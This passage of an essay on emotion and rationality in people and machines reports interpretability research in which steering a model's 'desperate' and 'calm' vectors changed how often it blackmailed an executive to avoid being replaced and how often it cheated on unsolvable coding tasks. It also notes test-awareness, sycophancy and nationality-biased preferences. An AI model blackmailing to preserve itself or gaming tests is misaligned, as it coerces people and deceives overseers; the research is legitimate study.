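The program's averages could be called emotions, since they mark decks as good or bad much as Damasio's bodily states do, but the word must then keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If "emotion" means anything that interrupts goals, limits attention or marks options, step 1 is very plausible, because any reasoner with many goals and limited time will need something of the kind. But step 2 is then false of machines that have such mechanisms. If the word means bodily or felt emotion, step 2 is more plausible,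 but the evidence for step 1 is only about people and doesn't show that a reasoner with a different design would need such emotion.

Neither meaning justifies the word "deficient". "Different" is easier to defend, since people seem to use one connected system for several jobs that engineers can handle separately. Fear, for example, interrupts what a person is doing, narrows their attention, prepares their body to run, and shows on their face, which warns other people. A machine with separate mechanisms for these jobs might be better at some and worse at others, and would probably make mistakes that people don't.

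### What the functional account leaves out

Simon's theory describes what fear does, but it doesn't explain why the woman feels it when the processor that responds to a key presumably feels nothing. This matters less for rationality as a measure of behaviour than it would for a theory of mind.

The account also assumes that some things matter more than others. The woman's fear could interrupt her tax return only because she already cared more about her son than about the deadline. An engineer can give a machine a list of priorities, but this doesn't explain what caring about someone is, or how a person comes to care.

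Some emotions don't fit either mechanism well. Grief may interrupt a widow's work for months, although she can no longer do anything for her husband. A defender of the functional account can say that grief is a side effect of attachment, which is useful while both people are alive. That would explain why people are capable of grief, but not what the widow's grief does for her reasoning now.

People also judge whether emotions are appropriate, not just whether they are useful. If a man is terrified of a harmless spider, his fear is mistaken even if it happens to get him out of a room just before the ceiling falls. De Sousa thought emotions could be rational or irrational partly because they can fit or fail to fit their objects. Fitting an object is a different kind of success from interrupting at a good moment.

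Simon left Neisser's point about development to another paper. Neisser thought that past experience shapes human thinking as a whole, as it shapes a mother's fear for her child. Over years, and through false alarms, she learns to tell the child's screams of pain from his screams of excitement, and this changes which sounds frighten her.

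## Do machines share the human mixture of reason and emotion?

When Neisser wrote that machines lacked emotion, he was describing the programs of 1963, which had not learned from human writing. Language models have learned almost everything from it, and they apologise, sound pleased to help and write convincingly about grief. A model that does this may only be describing emotions, it may have functional emotions (internal states that shift its attention or priorities as emotions do), or it may feel something.

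A convincing description of fear shows only that a system knows how frightened people talk. A novelist who has never been to sea can describe a sailor's terror. To find a functional emotion, researchers have to alter a state inside the system and see whether its behaviour changes as the emotion would change it. Evidence that a system feels anything is much harder to get. A model's own report is weak evidence here, as it was for arithmetic, because the model learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Examining its internal states can't settle the question without a theory of which states involve feeling, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

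### Emotions inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for functional emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a vector for each emotion. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 in stories about desperation and 3 and 2 across all the emotions, the "desperate" vector would be the difference, 2 and 0. A high first number in the model's activity on other text would then be a sign of desperation.

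The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the network's activity or subtracted them from it while the model was running. In one test, the model played an assistant at a company. It read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it tried to blackmail him.

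| Change to the network's activity | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

They used an early version of the model for this, because the finished one too often recognised that the situation was a test.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent when they strongly increased it. In one case where the increase led to cheating, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion. A machine can therefore be influenced by an emotion without describing it, as a person can when he hides his anger.

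The "desperate" vector also activated without any interference. In one run, it rose as the model's attempts at a task failed and dropped when a dishonest solution passed the tests. This fits Simon's account, in which emotion shifts a system's goals when circumstances change.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set a higher standard. They accept that a machine could have emotions without a body or conscious feeling, but they want evidence that its emotions reorganise its processing, as fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions until the danger passes. They argue that Claude's vectors influence its output only in the way any other feature of a conversation does, because the network performs the same fixed computation at every step. They point out that brain scans have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion,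 so a consistent "fear" vector may be closer to the concept of fear than to the emotion.

The fixed computation seems to me a weak objection, because a computer can run the same circuits throughout an emergency and still do very different things. A better objection is that these states may not last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and that the same vectors serve for the user and for fictional characters. But a model can look back at earlier text, so it may not need a lasting state to act consistently. Researchers could test this by giving a model alarming news and then an unrelated task, and measuring whether it overlooks details it would normally notice, and for how long.

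This model, then, has something like emotion by Simon's standard, but nobody has shown that it meets Goldenberg and Gross's standard. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't address feeling.

### Are a model's preferences consistent?

Simon's account also assumes that an agent cares about some things more than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices, using the formula

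P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ converts the value in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the value in brackets is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

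The largest models had circular preferences, like those of the collector with his paintings, in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight ways to answer the three comparisons between pairs are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

Consistency didn't make the preferences good ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

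It is less clear how much these preferences guide what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven newer models chose consistently. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which prize was at stake.

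Work for the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. This can't be only because the models do their best whatever the prize, as a professional might, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to try hard. Harmful prizes also made the work worse. Mazeika and colleagues had found that, in open-ended questions, the largest models picked their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. A model's preferences may therefore predict its answers when it is asked to choose, without motivating it to work harder.

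Small changes in wording can also change a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This prevents a habit of answering "A" from looking like a preference, but it also hides how often that habit determines an individual answer. That matters because a person who asks for advice usually gets only one answer.

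### Human biases in machines

If models learn from people, we might expect them to make human mistakes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. One pair of questions comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Suppose someone gives you $1,000 and offers you either $500 more or an even chance of $1,000 more. Now suppose you receive $2,000, but must either give back $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first case and gamble in the second.

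On questions like these, which test practical rationality by asking about preferences, more advanced models answered more like people and so less rationally. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, and the later and larger Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, which test theoretical rationality, more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

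However, language models that give good answers to well-known questions may not do so for new ones. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) note in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, which for a famous puzzle may include the solution.

Some biases are larger in machines than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But in moral dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias: they preferred doing nothing to acting more often than people did.

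In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose a woman knows that her brother is stealing from his employer. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when she asks whether to report him and when she asks whether to keep quiet. This bias is a fault in the models' practical reasoning that people did not share.

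### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Psychologists often blame human biases on quick, intuitive judgment, so longer reasoning might reduce them. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, giving seven models 30 business decisions, each in a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases. The score was the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the range of the scale. If mentioning an irrelevant high number moved the average from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale, the score would be 2/10, or 0.2.

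Models that reasoned at length were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, clearly went in the same direction as in people. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model. For example, a description that makes people more cautious might make a model less cautious. The models were still responding to irrelevant details, but they weren't reproducing the human error.

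The experiment did not test very long reasoning. Although Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 whatever the limit. However, *More or Less Wrong* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced errors caused by words such as "more" and "less" in comparison problems, which have definite answers. Written steps can help a model calculate which of two numbers is larger, but a business decision may involve no such calculation.

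Telling a model to avoid bias doesn't always work either. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised average accuracy on framing questions from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent, but lowered it from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent on questions about whether to take a reward now or later.

### A machine that predicts people

Researchers can also train a model to choose as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did.

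One of the tasks has two steps. In a common version, a player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other one. Suppose the left ship takes her to the right ship's planet, where she finds treasure. If she just repeats what worked, she will take the left ship again, but if she thinks about where the ships usually go, she will take the right ship. People mix these strategies, and according to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduces the mixture, including the share of poor choices, without any explicit mechanism for evaluating where each ship is likely to lead.

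In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". That may be too strong, since training also made Centaur's internal activity more similar to human brain activity. But Centaur's makers trained it to match human choices, so its human-like choices are weak evidence that machines naturally think as we do.

### Learning from people or from a reward

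An ordinary language model can acquire human patterns without anyone intending it. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that represents frustration will be better at predicting what the customer writes next. Developers then train the network to write the part of a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and in situations they haven't covered, the network can draw on what it has learned about people.

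*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to identify which stage of training produces a bias. Researchers take two networks that separately learned to predict text, then train some copies of each on one set of instructions and other copies on a second set. Biases shared by copies of the same network, whichever instructions they received, probably come from learning to predict text, while biases shared by all copies trained on the same instructions probably come from the instructions. As the title suggests, the biases originate in the text-prediction stage and the instruction stage modifies them. Bini and colleagues suspect that the second stage matters too, because developers reward answers that people like.

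Many people play recklessly after losing five chess games in a row. A language model may do the same if the losses are in its conversation, because it was trained on text about such people. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of its own games, not from human writing, and reckless play would have made it lose games in training. It also chooses each move from the position on the board, and the results of earlier games are not among its inputs.

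Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts later rewards hyperbolically, as people tend to. This kind of discounting can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because the later sum is worth only about $982 to it. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $470, so it prefers to wait for the $1,080. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000.

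Engineers who train a system on rewards usually have it multiply the value of a reward by the same fraction for each step of delay. If such a system chooses the $1,000 now, it will also choose the $1,000 when both payments are a year further away. It doesn't have the human inconsistency, because nothing in its design or training produced it.

A system that learns only from rewards could still develop functional emotions if they helped it manage several goals, as Simon thought they do for people. But those states need not resemble ours in any other way, whereas a language model may acquire even human habits that don't help it. Most current language models combine the two cases, since their developers also reward them for solving problems.

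### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought that machines would remain different from us in a way that matters morally. Today in Science History quotes his claim in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that, however intelligent computers become, theirs will always be an intelligence "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". As the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides, explains, he was attacking some uses of artificial intelligence, not its possibility. His argument is roughly this:

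1. People come to understand human problems by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people.
2. A computer does not live such a life, so it cannot face these problems in human terms.
3. Some decisions, such as a judge's, require someone who can.
4. Therefore people should not hand these decisions to computers, however capable the computers become.

He also worried about what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, which considers only how to achieve a goal. In his example, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral objections weren't enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. This is a fair warning about practical rationality, which can serve a terrible goal as well as a good one.

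Language models make step 2 less obvious than it was in 1976. They have learned from millions of accounts of human problems, and Claude's vectors suggest that some of what they learned affects their decisions. Weizenbaum could reply that a model can have a "grief" vector without having anyone to lose.

### Judgment without anger or fatigue

Someone waiting for a judge's decision might prefer a judge who is never tired, angry or afraid. In 2011 Shai Danziger and his colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually do worse, tended to come last in a session, so hunger and fatigue may not explain the difference.

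Bail decisions in New York provide better evidence. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a program on past cases to predict which defendants would commit crimes or fail to return to court. They estimated that following its predictions could have reduced these outcomes by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people. They could only estimate the reduction because nobody could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

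That program learned from what defendants did, not from what people write, so its success is a poor guide to language models. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a study in which language models' biases in medical recommendations were often larger than those of practising doctors. Language models don't get hungry, but their advice may still change when someone relabels the options.

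Removing an emotion doesn't always improve judgment either. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude less "nervous", it blackmailed the executive more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. Making it more "calm" reduced blackmail but also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong. As with Shiv's investors, whether less emotion helps depends on the emotion and the task.

Weizenbaum and his opponents therefore disagree partly about facts. Researchers can compare how often judges and programs are wrong about who will return to court and how consistently they treat similar cases, and can test whether a program detects unusual cases. Weizenbaum also worried that officials would take less responsibility for a decision once a computer had recommended it, which researchers can study too.

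Even if everyone agreed that a program made fewer mistakes than judges, Weizenbaum could say that a defendant who may lose his freedom is owed a decision by someone who understands what that loss means and has to answer for causing it. His opponents could reply that something is also owed to defendants jailed by mistake, who would rather have their freedom than a judge's understanding. More accurate measurements won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a fair decision requires.
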